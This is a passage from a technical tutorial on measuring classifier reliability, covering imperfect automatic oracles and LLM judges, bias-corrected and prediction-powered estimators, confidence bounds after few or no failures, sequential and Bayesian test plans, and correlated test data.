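Guerriero prefers the rules and the forest to the vote because underestimating reliability is safer than overestimating it. But the design of the experiment favours them. Someone has to know which digit each image shows to sort the images into digits below 5 and digits from 5 up, and the oracle is supposed to work without that knowledge. If a wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, it would land in the wrong group five times out of nine, so the two rules alone would catch more than half of all failures without a false alarm. Guerriero gives no results without these rules, so we cannot tell how well the other two methods work by themselves.

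One of the rules also contains a mistake. As printed, it fails an image from the upper group if its label is 5 or less, so it would fail every 5 that the network reads correctly. About 9% of MNIST digits are fives, and failing them all would have lowered the estimate to 0.87 or less. The reported values are all at least 0.92, so the program probably used "less than 5".

He also does not report how many of the tests came from each group. An equal split would be fine, because digits below 5 make up about 51% of MNIST. With a lopsided split, 1 − F/T would not estimate reliability on the whole pool, and he would have needed the weighted estimator. Either way, he compared both oracles with the true labels on the same tests, so the errors he found in them are real.

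### Later oracles

In his doctoral thesis, *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, Guerriero (2022) tried two further oracles on nine networks, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes). He repeated each experiment 30 times.

The first oracle, ICOS, keeps the three methods from 2020 but allows other groups. For MNIST he grouped the digits into those without straight lines (0, 3, 6, 8, 9), those with only straight lines (1, 4, 7), and the remaining two digits (2, 5). For CIFAR-10 he separated animals from everything else. He again took the groups from the true labels, but he explains that a real system might infer them from its surroundings. For example, a camera pointed at a garden will not photograph an aeroplane.

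PAOC, the second oracle, doesn't need such knowledge. A clustering algorithm groups classes that have similar training images, such as 4, 7 and 9. One extra network then assigns each new image to a cluster, and another picks a label within that cluster. PAOC flags a failure if the label from the network under test is outside the cluster or differs from the label picked by the second extra network.

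Guerriero compared both with a vote of three networks and with SelfChecker, an existing monitor that checks whether the activity in a network's internal layers fits its final answer. The table gives his results for one network per collection. Here s is the share of failures that the oracle caught and f is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flagged.

| Oracle | MNIST (A): s | f | CIFAR-10 (D): s | f | CIFAR-100 (H): s | f |
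|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICOS | 0.78 | 0.0075 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| PAOC | 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| SelfChecker | 0.80 | 0.053 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Vote of three | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.36 | 0.044 | 0.42 | 0.023 |

SelfChecker caught the largest share of failures on five of the nine networks, but ICOS and PAOC gave the best estimates of accuracy overall, with no significant difference between them. An oracle that finds many failures can still miscount them if it also flags many correct answers. When Guerriero ran ICOS with all the rules from the decision trees instead of only the most dependable ones, it caught more failures on MNIST, but its false alarms rose about fifteenfold.

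The results of ICOS depend heavily on how the classes are grouped. On network D, s rose from 0.61 to 0.85 when Guerriero replaced animals and non-animals with two arbitrary halves of the class list, while f stayed at 0.22. The arbitrary halves happen to separate cats from dogs and cars from lorries, which are easy to confuse, while the division into animals and non-animals keeps each pair together.

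He then tested three of the oracles with misleading training data. He swapped the labels of two digits in the training set and retrained the network, but left the images from use unchanged. He calls this label shift, a term that more often means a change in how common each class is. A network trained this way misreads nearly every image of the two digits, or about a fifth of all the images.

ICOS did best when Guerriero swapped the labels 2 and 7, which both versions of ICOS put in different groups. When he swapped 5 and 6, the version that only separated digits below 5 from the rest did much worse, because it put 5 and 6 in the same group. The version with three groups separates them. All the oracles did badly when he swapped 6 and 8, which neither version of ICOS separates. PAOC and SelfChecker had learned from the same swapped labels as the network, so they marked the network's mistakes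 as correct. An oracle that misses all of these mistakes overstates reliability by about 0.2. Guerriero left the vote out of this test because every voting network would have learned the swap.

The thesis proposes to run an automatic oracle all the time and call in human labellers when its estimate drops below a threshold. This is sensible, but the estimate might never drop after a change like the swap of 6 and 8.

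### How the oracle's errors bias the estimate

The size of the bias follows from s and f. Let θ be the true failure probability, 1 − R. The oracle flags a test either because the network failed and the oracle caught it, which has probability θs, or because the network was right and the oracle flagged it anyway, which has probability (1 − θ)f. The share of tests that it flags is therefore, on average,

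q = θs + (1 − θ)f.

(This f is unrelated to the f_j of the weighted estimator.) Take a network with a true reliability of 0.96 and an oracle that catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. Then

q = 0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.028 + 0.048 = 0.076,

and the apparent reliability is 0.924. That is close to what Guerriero got from his rules and random forest in 2020, although other pairs of s and f would give the same number. Most of the flags are false alarms, even though the oracle is right about 95% of correct answers, because there are 24 correct answers for every failure.

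Anyone who knows s and f can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (q − f)/(s − f).

In the example this gives (0.076 − 0.05)/(0.7 − 0.05) = 0.04, the true value. Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. It requires s to be larger than f, meaning that the oracle flags a larger share of failures than of correct answers.

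The bias can go in either direction. Missed failures and false alarms cancel out when the failure probability θ equals f/(f + 1 − s), which is 0.143 for this oracle. The oracle makes the estimate too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it. So an oracle that overestimates the failure probability of a good network may underestimate it if the network deteriorates.

For ICOS on network A, the errors cancel at a failure probability of 0.034. At a true reliability of 0.96, its estimate would be 0.961, which looks excellent. If the true reliability fell to 0.90 and s and f stayed the same, the estimate would be 0.915. A close match in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that an oracle will be accurate elsewhere.

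### Auditing the oracle

In practice s and f are unknown, so a team has to estimate them from an audit, a sample of outputs that both the oracle and people judge. The audit must include outputs that the oracle passed, because checking only the flagged ones would show how many are false alarms but not how many failures the oracle misses.

Suppose the automatic oracle judges 20,000 images and flags 7.6% of them. People label another 500, drawn at random from the same log, and find 20 failures. The oracle caught 14 of these and also flagged 24 of the 480 correct answers. The estimates are s = 14/20 = 0.7 and f = 24/480 = 0.05, and the corrected failure probability is 0.04.

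The variance of the corrected estimate has one term for each of the three estimated quantities:

variance = [q(1 − q)/T + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀]/(s − f)²,

where m₁ is the number of failures in the audit and m₀ the number of correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build their confidence intervals on this formula, with small adjustments for small samples. For the example it gives a standard error of 0.016. Estimating f contributes about 80% of the variance. If the true f were 0.06 and the team believed it to be 0.05, it would estimate θ at about 0.055 instead of 0.04.

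But the team could have estimated reliability without the automatic oracle. The 500 human labels alone give a Nelson estimate of 1 − 20/500 = 0.96, with a standard error of 0.009, about half that of the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate s and f, not to count failures directly.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is better than using the same labels for a direct estimate. The correction does best when about half of the answers are wrong, and needs a very accurate oracle when failures are rare. By their formula, if θ = 0.04 and the oracle is equally accurate on failures and on correct answers, it must be right about 96.6% of the time for the correction to be better, even if it judges an unlimited number of tests.

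### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It measures how much the failure rate reported by the oracle differs from the rate people found in the audit, and subtracts this difference from the oracle's reported rate on the large set, without estimating s or f. In the audit, the oracle flagged 38 of 500 images and people found 20 failures, so the oracle's rate was too high by 18/500 = 0.036. Its rate on the large set is 0.076, so the estimate is 0.076 − 0.036 = 0.040.

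A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human count and adds only part of the oracle's information:

estimate = human failure rate in the audit + λ × (oracle's rate on the large set − oracle's rate in the audit).

With λ = 0 this is the human count alone, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best λ is larger when the oracle tracks human judgement better. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variances of these estimators. In the example, the best λ is 0.35, and the paper's formulas give the following figures.

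| Method | Estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle alone, uncorrected | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 500 human labels alone | 0.040 | 0.0088 |
| Oracle corrected by s and f | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| PPI++ | 0.040 | 0.0077 |

The uncorrected oracle's estimate has the smallest standard error, but it is the only wrong one. PPI++ does a little better than the human labels alone, and a team would need about 645 labels to match it without the oracle. If the oracle were as good as ICOS on network A, the standard error would be 0.0055, and matching that without the oracle would take nearly 1,300 labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction by s and f, and that no estimator does better than PPI++ with the best λ when outcomes are either right or wrong.

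This holds when the audit and the tests come from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues show that the correction by s and f has an advantage when the distributions differ. Suppose the team did its audit in summer, when θ was 0.04, and in winter θ rises to 0.10 while s and f stay the same. The oracle will flag 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 11.5% of winter images. The correction gives (0.115 − 0.05)/0.65 = 0.10, the correct value, but prediction-powered inference subtracts the summer difference of 0.036 and gives 0.079. Because the correction allows θ to differ between the audit and the tests, a team can also add known failures to the audit to get a better estimate of s.

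The assumption that s and f stay the same is strong, though. The network makes different mistakes in winter as well as more of them, and an oracle that catches most confusions between vans and lorries in sunshine may miss them in snow. Guerriero's swapped digits are an extreme case, where s fell sharply because the network began making mistakes that the oracle could not detect. New human labels from winter are the only safe remedy, and they also make prediction-powered inference valid again.

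### Language models as judges

Most recent work on these corrections is about language models that grade other models' answers, where the grading model, or judge, is the automatic oracle. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while their corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

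They also tested real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the audit, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. None of the seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to improve on the human votes alone, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

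An audit that looks thorough can still be too small to measure rare failures accurately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so s was 0.87 and f was 0.03. To account for the uncertainty in both figures, the researchers redrew s, f and the set of papers 10,000 times and recalculated the corrected rate each time. If a team used an audit of this size to measure a failure probability of 4%, the uncertainty in f alone would add a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

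A judge's s and f can depend on which model it grades, so an audit done on one model may not be valid for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured s − f, the denominator of the correction, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. When Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers, s − f was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. For another judge, Mistral Large, the values were 0.38 and 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in q − f by 11. In one comparison, using a single audit for both models gave a confident result that the better model was worse. The toll team should therefore be wary of using the audit of version 3.2 for version 3.3, because the retrained network may make mistakes that the oracle is better or worse at catching.

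No correction can make up for a judge that finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitors agents carrying out transactions for customers. It caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged no failures at all. The paper concludes that a rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent human data. If s were known to be 0.2, no flags in 3,000 independent tests would put q below about 0.001 at 95% confidence, and θ below about 0.005. But with s = 0.02 the limit on θ would be about 0.05, and only human labels can show which value of s is right. The paper's figure of a fifth can't be used as s here, because it is a share of failure patterns and not of individual turns in a conversation.

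### Errors in human labels

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Zhao stresses that an actual failure differs from a judgement about it, and cites a study in which people overlooked some of the wrong answers language models gave, particularly to difficult questions.

The bias formula also applies to human labellers, who have their own s and f. Suppose labellers catch 95% of failures and wrongly fail 0.5% of correct answers. If the true failure probability is 0.04, they will measure 0.043, which is close enough for most purposes. If it is 0.001, they will measure 0.006, about six times the true value. The labellers' false alarms therefore limit how small a failure probability a team can measure, and a claim of 99.9% reliability needs much more careful labelling than a claim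 of 96%.

A second person should recheck every apparent failure and a random sample of the passes. There are few apparent failures, so rechecking them takes little work. But rechecking only those can raise the estimated reliability and never lower it, because nobody looks for the failures that the first person missed. Neither person should see the network's answer before deciding on the correct one, in case they go along with it.

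The two may agree because they make the same mistake. Zhao warns that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, and calls for audited reference cases. At the toll station, these could be vehicles whose class the team can look up in a registration database.

Some disagreements arise without anyone making a mistake. For example, a pick-up with a canopy might be a car or a van, depending on how the operator words its tariff. The team can best settle such cases when it writes the claim. If a few remain, it can report a range. With 20 clear failures and 5 unresolved cases among 500 tests, the estimated failure probability is between 4% and 5%.

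## Stating the uncertainty and choosing the number of tests

If a system passes all of its tests, R̂ is 1, whether the team ran 10 tests or 10,000. Ten passes are weak evidence of reliability, and 10,000 are much stronger, so anyone who reports R̂ should also report how far the true reliability could plausibly be from it. Some people take a record without failures at face value. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) describe a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a speaker called the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site.

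### Three intervals for the same tests

Suppose the toll team draws 1,000 images from a log covering the whole year and finds 20 failures. The estimated failure probability is then 2%. The team can calculate a 95% confidence interval in several ways. Each is designed so that, if the team repeated the whole exercise many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure probability.

The normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.13% to 2.87%.

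The Wilson interval contains every candidate value θ for which the observed 2% lies within 1.96 standard errors. The difference is that the standard error comes from the candidate θ and not from the estimate. The limits are the two solutions of

(F/T − θ)² = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/T.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the failure probability at which the chance of 20 or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the one at which the chance of 20 or more is 2.5%.

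| 95% interval for the failure probability | 20 failures in 1,000 | No failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.13% to 2.87% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.30% to 3.07% | 0% to 0.38% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.23% to 3.07% | 0% to 0.37% |

With 20 failures, the three intervals nearly agree. With none, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The normal interval is unreliable whenever failures are few. For example, if the true failure probability is 0.1%, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the interval then misses the true value. Across all possible results of those 1,000 tests, it contains the true value only about 63% of the time.

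The toll team's claim, that fewer than 3% of vehicles are mischarged, concerns only the upper limit. The team can therefore put the whole 5% risk on that side and calculate a one-sided bound, which is 2.9% by the Clopper–Pearson method. The version meets its target with this bound but would miss it with the two-sided interval, which reaches 3.07%, so the team should choose between the two kinds of limit when it writes the claim.

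When failures are few, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the right choice because its risk of error never exceeds the stated 5%. Wilson's method is accurate on average, but its risk of error can exceed 5% in particular cases. For example, after 1,000 tests with no failures, its one-sided upper bound on the failure probability is 0.27%, but a system with that failure probability would pass all 1,000 tests 6.7% of the time.

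### The bound after no failures, and the number of tests

The Clopper–Pearson bound has a simple form when no test fails. A system with failure probability θ passes T independent tests in a row with probability (1 − θ)^T. (Dependence between tests can make the bound too low.) Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for θ gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/T).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, the bound is about 3/T when T is large. It is 26% after 10 passes and 0.03% after 10,000.

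A team can also choose the claim first and then work out T. To claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, it needs 0.999^T to be at most 0.05, which takes 2,995 tests without a failure. If the plan allows one failure, the chance of zero or one failure must be at most 0.05, which raises T to 4,742.

| Claim at 95% confidence | No failure allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 |
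| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Higher confidence requires more tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor protection system whose tests had to establish, with 99% confidence, a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The plan was to run 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, though 4,603 would have been enough. Allowing one failure would have raised the minimum to 6,636.

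The plans that allow no failures need the fewest tests, but good systems often fail them. A network that fails once in 2,000 demands has half the failure rate allowed by a claim of 1 in 1,000, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. To have a 90% chance, it must fail at most about once in 28,000 demands. A team that expects some failures should therefore plan a larger test that tolerates them.

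If the aim is an estimate and there is no threshold to meet, the team can choose T from the margin of error it wants:

T = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/margin².

With an expected failure probability of 4% and a margin of 1 percentage point, T is about 1,475.

### Stopping as soon as the results are clear

All these plans fix the number of tests in advance, even if early results make the outcome obvious. Farr describes a sequential procedure, proposed by Elliot and colleagues, in which the tester decides after each test whether to accept, reject or continue.

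In Farr's example, the minimum acceptable reliability is 0.7 and the target is 0.95. A program at the minimum should have a 5% risk of being accepted, and a program at the target should have a 10% risk of being rejected. After each test, the tester compares how likely the results so far are under the two reliabilities. A pass has a probability of 0.95 under the target and 0.7 under the minimum, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the target by 0.95/0.7, or 1.36. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or 1/6. The tester accepts the program when the product of these factors reaches 0.9/0.05 = 18 and rejects it when the product falls to 0.1/0.95 = 0.105.

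Nine passes give a product of 15.6 and ten give 21.2, so the tester accepts after 10 tests without a failure. Farr writes the rule as two straight lines:

- accept if F < −1.378 + 0.146T;
- reject if F > 1.074 + 0.146T.

With one failure, acceptance takes 17 tests. A second failure within the first six tests leads to rejection.

Acceptance doesn't show that the program has reached its target reliability of 0.95. The test was designed to screen out programs with a reliability of 0.7, and ten passes in a row, treated as a test of fixed length, give a lower bound of only 0.74.

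For the toll classifier, the minimum might be 0.97 and the target 0.99, with the same two risks. These reliabilities are much harder to tell apart, because a pass now multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. A failure divides them by three. The team accepts the version after 142 tests with no failures, 197 with one or 252 with two. It rejects the version if a third failure comes within the first 54 tests or a fourth within the first 109.

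The fixed plan of 99 tests without a failure checks for the same minimum reliability, but a network with a reliability of 0.99 would fail it 63% of the time. To keep both risks as low as the sequential test does, a fixed plan needs 436 tests, with up to seven failures allowed. At a true reliability of 0.99, the sequential test stops after fewer than 300 tests on average, although a single run can take longer.

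The order of the tests matters if testing can stop early. In the reactor project, it was convenient to run the simulated emergencies in batches of one type, such as all the pipe breaks together. Littlewood and Wright point out that testers who do this must run the whole set before they decide, because the first failure in a batch may not be the first in a random order. Likewise, the toll team shouldn't label all its daytime images first and stop before labelling any night images.

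### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the ordinary bound repeatedly and stopping as soon as it is met, without a sequential rule, raises the risk of accepting a version that should fail. Suppose that the true failure probability is exactly 3%, so a test of the claim "below 3%" should accept the version at most 5% of the time. The tester stops after 99 tests if there were no failures, otherwise continues to 157 and accepts at most one failure, and then continues to 208 and accepts at most two. Each plan alone would accept the version at most 5% of the time, but using them in sequence accepts it 9.3% of the time. Further checks would raise the risk again.

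The fixed-sample interval is wrong when the tester stops on a good result, because its derivation treats T as a constant and only F as random. In this case, T also depends on the results. The sequential test has stricter limits because they must account for every sequence of results that leads to acceptance.

### What to believe after no failures

A Bayesian assessor represents uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution. The assessor chooses a prior distribution before the tests, then updates it with the results to get a posterior. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived Bayesian formulas that combine random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about θ.

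A convenient prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After F failures in T tests, the posterior is again a beta distribution, and its mean is

(a + F)/(a + b + T).

With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. After T passes, the mean failure probability is 1/(T + 2), which is 8.3% for 10 tests and 0.01% for 10,000. The Bayesian bound is almost the same as the classical one. In Littlewood and Wright's example, reaching 99% confidence takes 4,602 passes with the Bayesian bound and 4,603 with the classical one.

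That agreement depends on the prior. Another common choice for an assessor without prior information is a = b = 0.5, which gives a 95% bound of 0.19% after 1,000 passes, against 0.30% with the uniform prior. An informative prior has a larger effect. With a = 1 and b = 1,000, the assessor starts as if the system had already passed 999 tests, and needs only 1,995 more passes to claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The assessor needs to justify assuming those 999 passes. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, a follow-up to Miller and colleagues' work, covers how to obtain prior information, combine it with test results, and adjust the estimate when tests and use have different input distributions.

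A posterior also gives the probability that future demands will succeed. With the uniform prior, after T passes and no failures, the probability that the next k demands all succeed is (T + 1)/(T + k + 1). After 1,000 passes, the next 1,000 demands therefore have about a 50% chance of all succeeding, whereas substituting R̂ = 1 into R^k would give a probability of 1.

Littlewood and Wright prefer predictive requirements of this kind. If we are 99% confident that θ is below 0.001, there is still a 1% chance that θ is somewhere between 0.001 and 1, and we can't tell from the bound alone how much that possibility adds to the risk of failure.

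They also considered what should happen after a failure. A regulator would want the fault fixed, and might then repeat the original test as if the system were new. This ignores the failure, though it may seem strict because it also gives the system no credit for its earlier passes. Any system that sometimes works will eventually pass a test of 4,603 demands if its makers can retake it often enough.

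Their alternative is to count all the tests since the beginning. With a uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 to 6,635. The repaired system must then pass 5,635 more tests if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, or 2,033 more if it came on the 4,602nd. A predictive requirement of a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands is initially just as strict, but one failure raises its total to 9,229, so the test after the repair is always longer than the one before it.

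Both rules assume that the repair left θ no worse than before. Littlewood and Wright concede that this isn't fully conservative, since a bad repair could do unlimited damage. The assumption is even stronger for a retrained network.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

A beta distribution gives a probability to every range of θ, but assessors rarely have evidence for that much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that experts can seldom be certain of a claim about reliability. Later work developed this approach into conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers all the priors that fit those beliefs, and reports the result for the one that supports the claim least.

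Suppose that earlier tests and similar systems make an assessor 90% sure that θ is at most 1 in 10,000. The claim to be tested is that θ is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After T passes, the odds in favour of the claim are

9 × (0.9999/0.999)^T.

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 830 passed tests, compared with 2,995 under the classical bound. But an assessor who is only 50% sure at the start needs 3,270, and one who is already 95% sure needs none. The method protects against unjustified detail in the prior, but its result still depends on whether the assessor's initial confidence is justified.

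A failure causes another problem if the assessor can't rule out that a good system is perfect. The worst prior is then one that put the whole 90% on θ = 0. A failure is impossible at θ = 0, so that 90% falls to zero, and no number of later passes will restore any confidence. An assessor who wants to allow for failures must therefore also justify a smallest plausible value of θ.

### Separating false positives from false negatives

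Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, applied this method to a classifier that can fail in two ways. Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Intervening unnecessarily is a false positive, and failing to intervene when necessary is a false negative. The monitor's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of these two errors.

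The study is mathematical and uses invented scenarios rather than road data. It compares assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who know only the number of failures. Within each group, some can justify a lower limit only for the total failure probability, while others can justify a lower limit of 10^−15 for each type. All of them start 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10^−10 and want to be 95% confident in a slightly higher bound.

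The four kinds of assessor need exactly the same number of tests as long as nothing fails, but different numbers after a single failure. Suppose the monitor fails once just after the assessors reach 95% confidence, which takes about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions. Assessors who know the type of failure and have separate lower limits need about 10^13 more correct decisions to regain that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as assessors who don't know the type. Those who know the type but have a lower limit only for the total can never regain it.

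Knowing the type of failure makes recovery harder because it can make the failure stronger evidence against the monitor. If the type is unknown, one failure is weak evidence, because a monitor at its target fails almost as often as one just above the bound. But if the failure was a false positive, a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor's failures are nearly all false negatives, with false positives at the lower limit of 10^−15. A false positive is then about 100,000 times as likely to come from a bad monitor. By the same reasoning, raising the lower limit for false positives to 10^−12 would cut the further decisions needed by only about 60%, so the added difficulty isn't due only to the extreme limit.

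Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse data can give dangerously optimistic results even when the assessor uses them conservatively. If the failure types are missing, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. Recording the types is simpler where possible, and the toll team could easily note whether each wrong toll was too high or too low.

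The scenario assumes that labels are correct and decisions are independent, and its targets are illustrative. One car could not realistically demonstrate them, because making 9 × 10^11 decisions at ten per second would take nearly 2,900 years.

### How low a failure probability tests can show

Two papers from 1993 built a general argument on this problem of scale. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10^−9. Its mean time to failure must then be about 10^10 hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

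Butler and Finelli also examined whether debugging could shorten the testing. Reliability growth models predict the failure rate after each repair from the history of earlier ones. They fitted such a model to six experimental programs and extended the trend until it reached the required rate. For one program, this meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The shortest time for any of the six was 45,000 years.

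They allow one exception. A system that receives only one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. Few real-time systems are like this, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Labelling an image certainly takes longer than classifying it. To claim fewer than one failure in a million demands, testers need three million labelled images without a failure, and labelling them at ten seconds each would take over 8,000 hours.

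Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with no information and sees a system run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. An even chance of surviving 10^9 hours therefore requires 10^9 hours of failure-free testing. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, and needs an even chance of surviving a million, must have given the system nearly an even chance of surviving that long before testing began.

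Such a belief would have to come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources. If a development method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, a uniform prior gives it an 11/12 chance of succeeding again, which is far from near-certainty. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Building several versions and combining their outputs by vote helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. Combining all this evidence justifies more confidence than any one part of it, but in their judgement not dramatically more.

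*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, although the standard recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way.

The argument doesn't rule out more modest figures. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, holds that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. The reactor system in Littlewood and Wright's paper had a testable requirement, a failure probability of only 1 in 1,000, because the plant had other lines of defence, including a simple secondary system without software. Similarly, if a weighbridge or a clerk can catch a classifier's mistakes, a few thousand tests may be enough to support the figure it needs.

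In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their earlier paper and stood by its main message. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as the 10^−4 or 10^−5 that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They also proposed that good development practice counts mainly as evidence that software may contain no faults at all. That argument can be strong for a few lines of code, but it hardly helps with an image classifier, for which Salako and Muhammad justify their lower limits partly by the errors that persist in the best pedestrian detectors.

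Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted, rather than whether there are enough tests. For example, a team that records no failures on three million labelled images might calculate an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, but if its labellers missed a few failures, the true rate could be several times higher.

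## Keeping the tests independent of each other and of the model

Tests often come in groups with similar outcomes, such as neighbouring frames of one video, several scans of one patient, or requests from one user. If a network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. The second failure adds little information, but the standard confidence intervals count it as an independent result.

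As with the digits that came ten to an envelope, R̂ is still correct on average, but it varies more around the true reliability than the binomial formula predicts, so the interval is too narrow.

### The design effect

Suppose a team draws 200 video clips at random and labels 100 frames in each, for a total of 20,000 tests. Let θ be the failure probability and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip. If one frame fails, another frame from its clip fails with probability θ + (1 − θ)ρ. With θ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.1, this probability is 13.6%, compared with 4% if the outcomes were independent.

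Each outcome has a variance of θ(1 − θ), and each pair of frames within a clip has a covariance of ρθ(1 − θ). A clip has m frames and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of failures has a variance of

mθ(1 − θ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey statistics. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. Here it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 20,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,835 independent tests. The standard error is 0.0046, which is √10.9 = 3.3 times the 0.0014 given by the binomial formula. A nominal 95% interval calculated without accounting for the clips would contain the true value only about 45% of the time.

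| Clips | Frames per clip | Labels | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10.9 | 1,835 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.9 | 1,053 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 1.9 | 10,526 |

The team gets a larger effective sample from one frame in each of 2,000 clips than from 20,000 frames in 200 clips, with a tenth of the labelling. However many frames the team labels per clip, 200 clips are equivalent to at most 200/ρ = 2,000 independent tests.

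### Estimating the correlation

A team can estimate ρ from its own results if it records which tests belong together. Suppose the toll team picks 50 days at random from a year and labels 20 vehicles from each. The network fails on 20 of the 1,000 vehicles. It has no failures on 40 of the days, one failure on each of six days, two on each of two days, four on one day, and six on one foggy day.

Dividing the standard deviation of the 50 daily failure rates, 0.054, by √50 gives a standard error of 0.0077. The binomial formula gives 0.0044. The squared ratio of the two is the design effect, about 3.0, and solving 1 + 19ρ = 3.0 gives ρ = 0.11. The 1,000 tests therefore estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 330 independent tests would.

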